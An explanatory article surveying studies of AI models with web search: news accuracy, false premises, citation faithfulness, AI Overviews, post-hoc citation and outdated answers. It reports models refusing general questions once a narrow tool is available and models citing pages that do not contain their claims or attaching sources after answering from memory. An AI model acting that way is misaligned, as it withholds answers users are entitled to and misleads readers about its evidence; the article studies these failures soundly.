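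All six models had web search. Four scored above 90%: Gemini 3 Flash (95.6%), Grok 4 (95.0%), Gemini 3 Pro (93.7%) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (90.4%). GPT-5 scored 85% and GPT-4o mini 69%. The study has no scores without search, so it doesn't measure how much search contributed. Random guessing would score 20%, and ruling out implausible options might raise that somewhat, but it's hard to see how a model could reach 95% on that day's news without looking it up.

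Accuracy fell by 11 to 22 points when the models had to write their own answers instead of choosing from five options. The written format is closer to how people use a chatbot, since someone asking about the news doesn't normally supply a list of possible answers.

Every model did worst in Hindi, with an average of 79.3%. The models often cited English pages, such as English Wikipedia, for questions in other languages, and most often for questions in Hindi. A Hindi speaker might therefore get an answer from an English article that lacks details in the Hindi report. A model's overall score doesn't show that it does worse in Hindi.

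Most of the errors came from the search. Three models voted on the cause of each wrong answer, attributing 38.8% to a failure to retrieve useful material and another 32.7% to pages on the right topic whose details didn't answer the question. The October story about Tarn Valley would belong in the second group. A more capable model might detect the mismatch, but it would still need to find the annual report.

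### False premises

A question can also contain a mistake. Suppose someone asks, "Why did Tarn Valley's revenue fall in 2025?" Revenue rose, so a good answer would correct the question. But if the model searches for reasons for the fall, it might find stories about weak demand for pumps and could write a convincing explanation of something that never happened.

Suzgun and colleagues tested this by changing one detail in each news question, such as who did something or when. They also added a sixth option, that there wasn't enough information to answer. Grok 4 scored 70%, well ahead of the other models. GPT-5 fell from 85% on the original questions to 19%, barely better than the 17% it would get by guessing.

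The results show that access to accurate news reports is not enough to make a model reject a false premise. Since search was on throughout, they don't show whether it made the models more or less likely to accept one. They also show how much accuracy depends on the people asking, so a test made up entirely of well-formed questions will overestimate how well a system performs for users who misremember a name or a date.

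### Stable facts and unnecessary tools

Whether search helps with facts that don't change depends largely on how obscure they are. SimpleQA is a set of short questions that were difficult for earlier models and whose answers should stay the same over time. Fan and colleagues note that GPT-5 with reasoning and web search reached 95.1% on it. About 3% of the benchmark's own answers are thought to be wrong, so there is little room for improvement. Gemini 3 Pro, answering from memory, scored 72.1% on a related set, SimpleQA Verified. The models and questions differ, so the 23-point gap does not measure the effect of search, but it suggests that search can still correct many errors about obscure facts.

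A model may not signal that it needs help with such facts. In a separate test, Fan and colleagues asked models about invented artworks and research papers, and about real but little-known ones. The models were more likely to decline when the item was invented and more likely to make something up when it was real. Fan and colleagues suggest that a model has often seen enough about a real item to guess, but not enough to guess correctly.

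With common facts, search has almost nothing to repair. Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Get in the Way*, examined what happens when a model has a tool that it doesn't need. They wrote 500 pairs of questions in ten subjects. One question in each pair called for a specialized tool, such as a lookup for the current weather in Paris. The other was on the same subject but needed only general knowledge, such as which layer of the atmosphere contains most weather. They put the general question to six models, first with no tool and then with the tool available:

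| Model | Correct, no tool | Correct, tool available | Used the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4% | 23.4% | 7.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6% | 59.4% | 19.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 65.6% | 26.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 95.8% | 94.6% | 2.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6% | 100.0% | 16.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8% | 38.0% | 76.0% |

Overall, the share of correct answers fell from 98.2% without a tool to 63.5% when one was available. Each question appeared in both settings. Of the 2,945 answers that were right without a tool, 1,056 became wrong or missing when one was available, while 16 of the 55 wrong answers became right. This is the reverse of the search example with 1,000 questions, because nearly every answer here was already right without a tool and few were left to correct.

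Most of the harm came from having a tool available, not from bad tool results. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite lost three-quarters of its correct answers while using the tool less than 8% of the time. For instance, it correctly identified an anemometer, an instrument that measures wind speed, when it had no tool, but replied that it could only provide weather information when a weather tool was available. The models seem to have restricted their answers to the tool's purpose. Llama, by contrast, called the unnecessary tool for 76% of the questions.

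Paturi and colleagues then repeated the general questions after the model had used the tool for the other question in the pair. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy barely changed, falling from 59.4% to 56.0%, but 145 individual answers changed. The model regained 64 lost answers and lost 81 others, a net loss of 17. Llama recovered much of its loss, rising from 38.0% to 65.2%.

Other tools may not have this effect. The tools tested were narrow, quite unlike a general web search, and the models are older than today's best. Paturi and colleagues asked each question only once per setting, although chance could hardly explain a fall from 99.4% to 23.4%. Two of the six models were almost unaffected, which suggests that developers can avoid the problem.

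A one-sentence instruction about the scope of the tool may be part of the remedy. When Paturi and colleagues added one, Flash-Lite's score rose from 23.4% to 64.4%. The instruction recovered most of the lost answers across the six models, but it also made some models less likely to use the tool when they needed it.

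## Whether a cited source supports the claim

When Fan and colleagues gave models web search, the models seldom cited papers that didn't exist, but they still often cited real papers for claims that weren't in them. A careful reader would also ask whether the source suits the question and whether its purpose fits what the user needs.

### Four ways a citation can fail

*Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong et al., 2026) gives real examples of all four failures. Asked which parts of the United States might gain from climate change, GPT-5 cited the Fifth National Climate Assessment, a US government report. The report would have been an ideal source, but its website had gone offline about nine months earlier, so a reader who followed the link would have found nothing.

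In the second example, the cited page exists but doesn't contain the claim. Grok 4.1 Fast compared two systems that detect objects in images and wrote that one, YOLO v1, had 24 convolutional layers and 2 fully connected ones. Both numbers are correct, but neither appears in the tutorial Grok cited. They come from the paper that introduced YOLO v1.

When Claude Haiku 4.5 explained why people should avoid exercise after giving blood, it accurately reported a warning about dizziness and bruising, but it cited a fitness app's blog, which is a weak source for medical advice.

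The last example concerns the source's purpose. Someone asked whether probiotics reduce the chance of illness after swimming in dirty water, and Perplexity's Sonar cited a promotional blog post from a probiotics brand. The post also failed the other tests, since it mostly discussed chlorine and never made the claims that Sonar credited to it. Purpose is separate from the type of source. A pump maker may publish both an installation manual and a sales brochure, but only the manual is meant to help someone install a pump.

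### The CiteTrace study

These examples come from CiteTrace, a dataset that Seo and colleagues released in May 2026. They took 400 questions from each of 28 communities on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, for a total of 11,200. They chose subjects such as medicine, law, personal finance and home improvement, where a good answer takes expertise and companies have a reason to influence it. Between March 26 and April 9, 2026, they put every question to ten models with web search, using a prompt that didn't mention citations or favor any type of source.

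The models wrote 112,000 answers with about 1.27 million citations. Seo and colleagues tried to download every cited page and succeeded for 58.3% of the 396,670 distinct addresses. The downloaded pages accounted for 63.2% of the citations. Removing code fragments, very short extracts and other unusable cases left 761,495 citations.

An older model, GPT-4o mini, then compared each cited sentence with the text of the page and chose one of five labels:

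| Label | Meaning | Share of citations |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | The page makes the claim | 61.2% |
| Amplified | The page makes a weaker or narrower claim | 7.1% |
| Contradicted | The page argues the opposite | 1.1% |
| Misattributed | The page has related material, but on a different point | 6.1% |
| Fabricated | The claim is not on the page | 24.5% |

Seo and colleagues count the last two groups as unfaithful, reasoning that a reader could not verify the claim on these pages. That gives a rate of 30.6%. But most readers would also want to know if a page contradicted the answer. If every label except "supported" counts as a failure, the rate is 38.8%.

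In 2023, Nelson Liu and colleagues found that 74.5% of citations in four AI search engines supported the sentence they accompanied, as reported in *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (Zhen, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The two studies used different questions and methods, so comparing them can't show whether citations have improved or worsened since 2023.

GPT-4o mini sorted each page by subject and type of publisher, and a fixed table gave each combination a suitability score from 1 to 5. A forum scores 5 for programming, where developers test one another's solutions, and 1 for medicine. A panel of ten experts in each subject rated the same combinations, and their ratings were close to the table's. Overall, 27.1% of citations scored 1 or 2. The share was 38.3% for pages about medicine, law and finance, and 21.1% for other subjects.

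The table is crude because it rates kinds of publishers, not individual pages. In finance, company pages and news stories both score 3, so Tarn Valley's annual report would score the same as the October story about a single quarter, even though the report is the best source for the company's revenue.

A similar table was used to score how well each page's purpose fitted the question. On this test, 5.1% of citations failed, partly because 73.1% of the cited pages existed mainly to inform. Only 0.42% of citations failed on faithfulness, suitability and purpose together, about the share expected if the three kinds of failure were unrelated, so a check for only one of them would miss many bad citations.

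### How far to trust the 30.6%

On a sample of 200 citations, the automated judge's faithfulness labels matched the majority view of three human annotators 90.5% of the time, and its labels for the type of publisher matched 83.0% of the time. A different judge might still produce different totals, so Seo and colleagues put more weight on comparisons between models than on the exact rates.

One of their own examples shows how the judge can be too strict. GPT-5 wrote that about 99.4% of people infected with Covid-19 did not die, and cited a page from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The judge labeled the claim fabricated, because the page doesn't contain that figure. But the page does estimate 146.6 million infections and 921,000 deaths, and

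$$1 - \frac{921{,}000}{146{,}600{,}000} \approx 0.994.$$

GPT-5's number can be calculated from the page with simple arithmetic. By the judge's standard, 15% could also count as fabricated if the model had calculated it from a page that gave only Tarn Valley's two revenue totals. Any calculations of this kind raise the 30.6% figure.

Missing pages are another source of error. Seo and colleagues failed to download 67.9% of addresses on forums and question-and-answer sites, often because those sites block automated visitors. They therefore describe their failure rates as lower bounds. This makes sense for suitability, since a forum is often a poor source for medical or legal advice. It is less convincing for faithfulness, because nobody knows whether models misreport forums more often than other pages, and the judge's strictness raises the measured failure rate.

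### Faithful citations and suitable sources

The models that reported their sources most faithfully tended to choose less suitable ones:

| Model | Checked citations per answer | Unfaithful | Unsuitable source | Answers with any failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5.3 | 12.3% | 30.1% | 71.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.7 | 13.1% | 31.7% | 89.5% |
| Sonar Reasoning Pro | 6.8 | 18.0% | 31.5% | 79.2% |
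| Gemini 3 Flash | 7.2 | 30.0% | 33.5% | 82.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12.7 | 33.1% | 30.1% | 94.0% |
| Sonar | 11.4 | 34.1% | 30.0% | 94.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 8.8 | 40.5% | 24.8% | 95.0% |
| GPT-5 | 5.8 | 42.3% | 8.0% | 84.7% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning | 9.0 | 42.6% | 24.6% | 96.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 6.4 | 44.8% | 14.2% | 89.7% |

GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 show the contrast most clearly. GPT-5 took 41.8% of its citations from official institutions and only 5.3% from blogs and social media. For Haiku, the shares were 12.8% and 31.8%. The trade-off may arise because a blog post often answers a question directly, while an official page may only provide the data needed to work out the answer, as in the Covid example.

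Part of the contrast may come from how the study collected its sentences. For OpenAI, xAI and Perplexity, Seo and colleagues took the two sentences before each citation mark, although the citation may have applied to only one of them. For Claude, they used the `cited_text` field, which in Anthropic's search responses holds a short quotation from the page, not the sentence Claude wrote. In the blood-donation example, the sentence attributed to Claude repeats the blog word for word. If this happened throughout, the judge was comparing pages with extracts from the same pages, and the low rates for the two Claude models don't measure how faithfully Claude reports its sources.

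Even among the eight models other than Claude, those with fewer unfaithful citations tended to use more unsuitable sources.

Models from the same company generally had similar results. Seo and colleagues calculate that differences between providers explain 88% of the variance in the ten models' averages for faithfulness and 96% of the variance in their averages for suitability and purpose. Among individual citations, the choice of model accounts for only about 9% of the variation in faithfulness and about 4% for suitability. Knowing the provider therefore helps predict a model's average but does little to predict whether a particular citation is sound.

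Seo and colleagues suspect that the search systems are responsible, since a company's models usually share one. The two Perplexity models had almost the same suitability rates, which fits this explanation. But Sonar Reasoning Pro had about half as many unfaithful citations as Sonar, so the way a model uses the pages it finds can also make a large difference. A company's models also share training methods and citation formats, and the study did not vary the search system and the model separately. If search is the main cause, developers could improve suitability by limiting searches to approved sites, though that wouldn't make a model report those sites more accurately.

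### Several citations in one answer

Seo and colleagues found at least one faulty citation in 71.3% to 96% of answers, depending on the model. Of the ten models, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest rate and the reasoning version of Grok 4.1 Fast had the highest. An answer counts toward these totals if even one checked citation is unfaithful, comes from an unsuitable source or has the wrong purpose, so an answer with more citations has more chances to be counted. The abstract says that up to 96% of users encounter at least one misleading citation, but that figure is a share of answers, not users. The introduction puts the maximum at 90%, although the detailed results support 96%.

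The effect is easy to calculate for unfaithful citations alone. If each citation has a 30.6% chance of being unfaithful, and an answer has five independent citations, the chance that at least one is unfaithful is

$$1 - (1 - 0.306)^5 = 1 - 0.694^5 \approx 0.84.$$

The assumption of independence is doubtful, because the five citations come from the same model answering the same question, often with the same search results. Most of the citations may support their claims if the search finds a page that answers the question directly, and most may not if it finds nothing useful. If the five citations always succeeded or failed together, the chance of at least one failure would be only 30.6%.

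The results for GPT-5 suggest that unfaithful citations cluster. GPT-5 averaged 5.8 citations per answer, and 42.3% of its citations were unfaithful. If failures were independent and every answer had the average number of citations, about 96% of answers would contain at least one unfaithful citation. The actual share was 80.9%. Some of the gap arises because the number of citations varies, and answers with only one or two lower the share more than answers with many raise it. Clustering could account for the rest. If it does, a reader who finds one bad citation has good reason to suspect the others in the same answer.

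### Google's AI Overviews

More than two billion people see AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that Google places above its search results. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending searches over 40 days in March and April 2026. Google showed an overview for 13.7% of the searches, but for 64.7% of those phrased as questions. The researchers divided the overviews into 98,020 claims and had Grok 4.1 Fast compare each claim with the cited pages.

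The cited pages did not support 11.0% of the claims. They didn't mention 7.0%, contradicted 2.7% and disagreed with one another about 1.4%. One overview described Artemis II as orbiting the Moon, but according to its source, the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit.

The true rate may be lower. Xu and colleagues didn't download pages from social media and video sites. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. They also downloaded some weather pages hours or days after Google had used them. The forecasts had changed by then, so a correct temperature could look like an error.

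The two studies used different tests, so the much better results for AI Overviews are not directly comparable with those for the models in CiteTrace. Xu and colleagues accepted a claim if any page cited in the overview supported it, whereas Seo and colleagues checked each citation against the text it accompanied. An overview could attach every citation to the wrong sentence and still pass Xu and colleagues' test. Unsupported claims also seem to cluster in some AI Overviews, since 41.9% of overviews had none, about twice the share expected if each of 13 claims failed independently.

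A later study of health questions had much worse results. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) put 3,611 questions to Google in September 2026. According to their automated classifier, the cited pages supported only 47.1% of the cited statements that it could check. The classifier was stricter than human coders, and correcting for this raises the estimate to 56.7% (95% confidence interval 45.3% to 68.6%). Of all statements, 20.8% made factual claims with no citation. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. Google's overview advised keeping the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended.

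Xu and colleagues found support for 94.8% of health claims, but in only 74 health overviews, all from trending searches. Agnoli and colleagues used longer and often more complicated questions from a medical benchmark, and a different automated judge. They found that support fell from 52.2% for the simplest questions to 46.3% for the most complex. A low error rate on popular searches is therefore weak evidence of a low error rate on the questions a worried patient might ask.

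They also graded the overviews against criteria written by physicians, and found no relationship between an overview's accuracy and the share of its cited statements that the sources supported. Overviews without citations scored about as well as those with citations. Gemini, the model behind the overviews, may have written much of the content from what it learned in training and added citations afterward, but testing that would take a different kind of experiment.

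CiteTrace contains a small example of the same pattern. Ten models gave the same answer, that standard fish-oil supplements contain a negligible amount of vitamin A, but the share of unfaithful citations in their answers ranged from 0% to 100%. The models were equally reliable on this question, but some of their answers would have been much harder to check.

### Sources written by AI

A page that supports the claim may still add little evidence if another AI system wrote it. For *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Pangram, a program that detects AI-generated writing, flagged about 16% of the cited sources, with the highest share for questions about the environment.

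A detector can make mistakes, and AI-written text can be accurate. Tarn Valley, for example, could use a chatbot to draft a good summary of its own results. The greater danger is that a citation can look like independent evidence when it isn't. Suppose a website publishes automatically written company profiles, and one gives Tarn Valley's growth as 12%, a figure that a model generated without looking it up. If a chatbot cites the profile for 12%, its answer matches the source, as a reader who opens the link can confirm. If two other sites copy the profile, the chatbot can cite three sources that all repeat the same unsupported figure.

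Companies may also create such pages on purpose. Allaham and Diakopoulos describe how brands use AI-generated content to rank themselves first in lists of the "best" products, hoping that AI search engines will repeat the ranking.

### Whether readers check

Most readers don't open citations, which makes bad ones more harmful. In a user study in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026), hover and click rates for references stayed below 25% on every platform. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. User satisfaction was high even for systems with less accurate references.

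Citations may make readers trust an answer more, whether or not they look at them. Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues observed this in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026), when 20 people used Copilot in Microsoft's Edge browser. When participants checked a fact, they often went to the same sources Copilot had used, which can reveal a misquotation but not an error in the source.

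In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) asked people to judge pairs of answers, then showed them the same pairs with added explanations. Naming the sources raised trust more than any other explanation tested, but only for factual or technical questions. On subjective questions, participants largely ignored the sources. Participants' trust didn't always match the quality of the answers.

People can still use sources well when they have a reason to read them. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) summarizes earlier work by Kim and colleagues, in which sources made people more confident in AI answers. Checking those sources also helped people better tell which answers they could rely on, although some still relied on wrong ones.

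A larger experiment, *Catch Me if You Search* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2025), is more encouraging. In it, 560 people rated the accuracy of AI answers that were true, slightly false or wildly false. One true answer was that swallowed gum generally passes through the body, and the slightly false version added that it often blocks the intestines. One group saw only the answers, another also saw three Google results, and a third ran a search themselves.

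Both groups with search results gave the false answers lower ratings than the group without them. Only the people who searched for themselves also gave true answers higher ratings, and they were more confident in their judgments. Participants were told to rate accuracy, so they had a reason to be careful that ordinary users may lack. The search results were also a separate check on the answer, not pages the model had chosen to support it.

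Better interface design can make citations easier to check. *Attribution Gradients* (2025) describes an interface that lets readers expand a citation, first to the relevant excerpt and then to evidence in the sources that the excerpt cites. In a lab study, people who used it made substantially better corrections to AI-written claims than people who discussed the papers with a chatbot, with about the same effort.

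## Whether the retrieved evidence produced the answer

A reader who checks every citation in an answer and finds that each page supports its claim still can't tell whether the model used those pages. It may have answered from memory and then attached sources that agreed, in which case the answer didn't come from the pages it cites. Agnoli and colleagues raised this possibility for Google's health overviews, but comparing pages with claims could not show whether it had happened.

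### Correct and faithful citations

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "post-rationalization" for when a model answers from memory and then looks for a source that agrees. In the paper's example, someone asks for the capital of Germany, and the model has two documents, one stating that the capital is Berlin and the other praising Berlin's nightlife. A citation to the first document is correct, but it is faithful only if the model took its answer from that document rather than from memory. Readers can't tell which happened, because the text is identical in both cases. A model that matches words carelessly might even cite the nightlife document, because "Berlin" appears in it.

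Under one definition, a citation is faithful if the model retrieved the document, the document supports the statement (support), and the document had a causal effect on the statement (dependence). Seo and colleagues instead called a citation unfaithful when the claim was not on the page, which is a failure of support.

Some systems write the answer first and then run a separate search for sources to attach, so their citations can't reflect how the answer was produced. Wallat and colleagues tested Cohere's Command R+, whose citations could reflect this because it reads the retrieved passages before it writes and adds the citations itself. They gave it real user questions with five Wikipedia passages each. After it answered, they took a short phrase it had given a citation for, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different passage and asked again. The added phrase didn't make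 that passage evidence for the answer, so if the model now cited the passage for the phrase, it was probably just matching words.

Command R+ cited the altered passage 12% of the time when it came from a random document. It did so 57% of the time when the passage was relevant to the question but the model hadn't cited it before, and 55% of the time when the model had cited it for something else.

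The 57% comes from one model, Command R+, working with documents that the researchers had altered, and it counts only cases in which the original phrase reappeared in the new answer, so it is not a general rate of after-the-fact citation. The model could also cite several documents for one phrase, so it may sometimes have kept the right citation and added the altered passage. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that their test assumes the added words don't change how the model reaches its answer, an assumption they did not verify.

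### A repeat of the test

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and required exactly one citation per sentence. When asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, the model named Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. They then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon's plot summary, although the article about Ledger was still in its context.

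On three sets of questions with Wikipedia passages, the citation moved to the altered passage for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of the cited sentences. On a fourth set, with passages from the wider web, the rate was 2.9%. The rate varies a great deal with the setup. These lower rates don't show that the earlier study's 57% for Command R+ was wrong, because the two studies used different models, prompts and scoring rules.

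Khan and Bhuyan also show how such a test can mislead. To find the effect of the added words, they subtract the rate at which the model cites the same passage without them:

$$\text{effect} = P(\text{cite} \mid \text{words added}) - P(\text{cite} \mid \text{no words added}).$$

In one version, they added the copied words to a passage that the model had already cited for another sentence. Without the added words, the model had cited this passage in all 69 cases. With them, it cited the passage somewhere in its new answer in 58 cases (84%), a drop of 16 percentage points, so the 84% alone is not evidence of word matching. When they counted only citations for the sentence they had copied from, the added words raised the citation rate by 13 points.

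Khan and Bhuyan point out that a citation may also move because the model is following instructions. A model told to answer from the passages could cite the cartoon summary once the words appear there. The test also doesn't show where the answer came from, since the model may have read "Heath Ledger" in the right article and then cited the wrong source. It does show that a few matching words can be enough to determine which source a model cites.

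Training a model to search well may not teach it to cite the pages it used. Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents that other researchers had built from the same Qwen model, mainly by rewarding correct final answers. None got detectably better at citing its sources, in a study large enough to detect a change of about seven points, and one did slightly worse on the web passages. Their training had not penalized wrong citations. However, the test supplied the passages, and the agents might behave differently when they run their own searches.

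van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the cause inside another small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They asked it for facts such as the capital of Uganda, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied internal values from one run into the other to see which of them changed the model's preference for adding a citation.

Much of the effect came from a match between names. When "Uganda" appeared in both the document and the question, the model carried forward a signal that made a citation more likely. Its internal representation of the answer, "Kampala", had less influence. Van Dort and Heuss restored more than 90% of missing citations by strengthening the parts of the model involved, which barely changed how often the answers were right. This suggests that citing and answering can be somewhat separate processes in this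 model. The experiment used short questions with one simple structure, so larger models with real search results may work differently.

### When memory and the text disagree

If a model's memory and a document both give 15%, the answer doesn't show which one the model used. Researchers therefore often give models a document that contradicts what the models learned.

In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked five models 450 factual questions and paired each question with a one-sentence "document" that contained a false answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When the models first answered from memory and received the false document in the next message, the rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0%. In that second setup, Claude followed the document 95.3% of the time for the most obscure subjects but only 71.7% for the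 best known.

The instructions mattered even more. On 100 of the questions, all five models followed the false document every time when told to rely on it alone. When told to use their own knowledge, they followed it between 6% (GPT-5.5) and 71% (DeepSeek V3) of the time. Differences like these help explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether models keep to what they learned in training or defer to the documents they are given.

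These results suggest that a model will use the right page when it finds it, but there are two reasons to doubt this. First, the models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly without a document, so they often had no correct memory to rely on instead of the document. Second, most of the questions were about fixed facts, such as who directed a film, whereas people often search for facts that change.

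Models seem less likely to update a fact from a supplied text when the fact is one that changes over time. This finding comes from *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2026), a review of one research group's work. Augenstein also warns that artificial tests exaggerate how often models disregard the text they retrieve.

A model may have learned the newer fact and still give the older one. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) examines cases in which four open models gave an outdated answer even though the researchers could get the newer one from them. Adding a date to the question produced the newer answer in 61% to 81% of these cases.

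### Facts that changed after training

*Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) tested models with search on 225 facts that changed after February 16, 2026, the latest training cutoff any of the models' developers had reported. The facts include 62 changes to US drug labels, 52 items of company financial news, 47 athletes' moves to new clubs and 43 deaths. The other 21 concern senior company officers and the classification of chemicals as causes of cancer. Each fact has an old value and a new one, so the researchers could distinguish outdated answers from other mistakes.

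The first test used GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, with the company's live web search. Search raised Luna's score on judging whether claims were accurate from 55.7% to 97.5%, excluding cases where it declined to judge. Luna searched in every episode, but in 53.6% of them it opened no pages and answered from the search results alone.

In one of those episodes, Luna was told that the date was August 8, 2026, and was asked whether Alex Chriss was PayPal's chief executive. Luna searched PayPal's website for Chriss's name and the word "CEO", received 18 results and opened none. It replied that he was, citing an out-of-date article on the site. Enrique Lores had taken over on March 1, and by June was trying to reverse an earnings slump, as Adams (2026) reported in *PayPal's shake-up reaches its investment unit*.

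The trace shows that Luna didn't read the article it cited, but it doesn't show what produced the answer. Luna could have learned Chriss's name in training, taken it from the question, or seen it in a snippet. The query made the mistake more likely, because a search for Chriss on PayPal's website will favor pages from Chriss's time in the job.

Live search results change, so Walters and colleagues also ran a controlled version. For each of 223 facts, every model got the same ten saved results, one of which led to a page with the current answer. The models could open pages and look for text within them. The researchers tested Luna again, along with six configurations of open models, two of which were the same Gemma model with and without reasoning:

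| Model | Opened no page | Correct on direct questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, live search | 53.6% | 93.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 9.9% | 91.8% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 13.4% | 94.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.6% | 92.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 7.9% | 95.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 64.6% | 92.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B, reasoning | 56.5% | 89.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.0% | 85.8% |

Luna opened pages far more often with the saved results than with live search, so how much a model reads depends on the search system as well as the model.

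Across the seven configurations, answers from snippets alone were outdated 6.4% of the time (87 of 1,366). The rate was 1.3% (8 of 632) when the model opened a page and cited it, and 1.7% when it opened a page but didn't cite it.

The models decided for themselves when to open a page, so the answers given with and without opening one come from different mixes of models and questions. Qwen3-8B, for example, had the lowest accuracy and also opened the fewest pages. The comparison therefore does not show that opening a page prevents four-fifths of outdated answers.

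Sports questions account for much of the gap. Among the open models, 53 of 262 sports answers from snippets alone were outdated, compared with 1 of 48 when the model cited a page it had opened. Without the sports answers, the two overall rates would fall to about 3.1% and 1.2%. Sports was hard partly because the snippets for at least 20 of the 47 athletes named both the old club and the new one, so a model that opened no pages had to choose between them.

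The failure rates might be higher in ordinary use, because most prompts required a fixed final line that allowed the model to say it couldn't verify the claim. In a separate check without search, adding this line reduced Luna's endorsement of false claims by 17.5 points.

### Putting the page in the prompt

To find out whether the page itself makes a difference, Walters and colleagues took the choice away from the model. They used 50 claims that an athlete still played for a former club. In one condition, the model had to find the evidence in the ten search results. In another, the researchers put the athlete's current Wikipedia page directly in the prompt. The table shows how often each model wrongly endorsed the claim, leaving out empty replies:

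| Model | No evidence | Search results | Page in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 25 of 50 | 14 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 5 of 30 | 11 of 47 | 1 of 50 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1 of 50 | 16 of 49 | 8 of 49 |

This is much better evidence of cause and effect, because the researchers changed the evidence while keeping the models and claims the same. Gemma hadn't opened a page in any of its 14 failures with search, and it made no such mistakes when it had the page. But giving the model the page also removed the other search results, some of which named the old club, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of the page from the benefit of having less outdated text around it.

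Qwen endorsed the old club in 8 of 49 cases even with the current page in its context, so supplying the evidence did not ensure that the model used it. It did better with no evidence, perhaps because it was then more likely to reject the claim or answer that it couldn't verify it.

Part of the trouble may be that a long page follows the question. In another experiment, the models had to find the one outdated line in a short list of facts. Walters and colleagues reran 157 failures, repeating the question after each page the model opened. This corrected 41 (26%), though a second attempt alone might have corrected some of these.

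### What happens inside the model

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each of which adjusts the internal numbers that will determine the next token. Researchers can use the numbers from an intermediate layer to estimate which tokens the model favors at that point. Walters and colleagues did this with three open models to compare how strongly they favored the old and new clubs.

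One question was about the footballer Anthony Gordon, who had moved from Newcastle United to Barcelona. The prompt began with a list of facts that gave his club as Newcastle, and a second version added his current Wikipedia page. With the page, Qwen3-8B answered Barcelona, but gpt-oss-20b still answered Newcastle.

When Qwen got such questions right, the new club typically moved ahead of the old one in the upper layers and stayed there. In its wrong answers, the new club led for a while, but the old one overtook it in the last few layers. gpt-oss-20b showed the same reversal. In Gemma's failures, the old club stayed ahead throughout. Adding the page raised the new club's score in all three models even when they failed, so the page still had an effect. But it raised that score less than in the successes, and it did much less to lower the old club's score.

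These measurements describe the failure but don't prove what caused it. The prompt named the old club, so the model may have favored Newcastle because it was in the training data, because it was in the list of facts, or for both reasons.

### Search tests without search

In the PayPal episode, Luna's query already contained the answer it went on to give. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) examines whether models often use web search to confirm an answer they already have.

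The researchers began with BrowseComp, the test of hard-to-find facts that Anthropic used to measure the benefit of filtering search results. They asked six models to answer its questions from memory, without any tools. On average, the models got 26.1% of the questions right, and MiniMax M2.5 got 44.5%. The scoring was generous, because a question counted as correct if any of four attempts was right, and the prompt told the models to guess when unsure. Even so, the models could answer many of the questions without retrieving any evidence.

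Next, the researchers let the models search a fixed library of documents from which they had removed everything that supported the right answers. Irrelevant and misleading documents remained. The average score fell to 6.2%, well below the score without search. MiniMax M2.5 fell to 8.0%, and Kimi-K2.6 dropped from 25.5% to 2.3%.

*LiveBrowseComp* interprets this as a sign that the models rely on search to confirm their guesses and go wrong when it can't confirm them. The misleading documents may well have drawn the models away from correct answers. But the two conditions also used different instructions. Without tools, the models had to commit to a best guess, while the standard search prompt told them to cross-check credible sources and avoid unsupported speculation. A model following the search prompt might withhold a correct guess because it found no evidence for it, which would lower its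 score even though many users would prefer that behavior.

Search records provide more direct evidence. For every model examined, more than half of the queries were built around information that first appeared in the model's own reasoning rather than in retrieved material. The share rose to over 60% later in the search. When a search returned a document that supported the right answer, the models used that evidence within the next three steps less than a third of the time.

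To prevent models from relying on memory, the researchers wrote 335 new questions. Each depended on at least one obscure fact from the previous 90 days. Without tools, every model scored below 2%. With search, scores were between 14 and 36 points lower than on BrowseComp:

| Model | BrowseComp | LiveBrowseComp |
|---|---|---|
| Seed 2.0 | 77.3% | 41.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1% | 43.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.3% | 41.4% |
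| GLM 5.1 | 68.0% | 33.9% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 60.4% | 28.0% |
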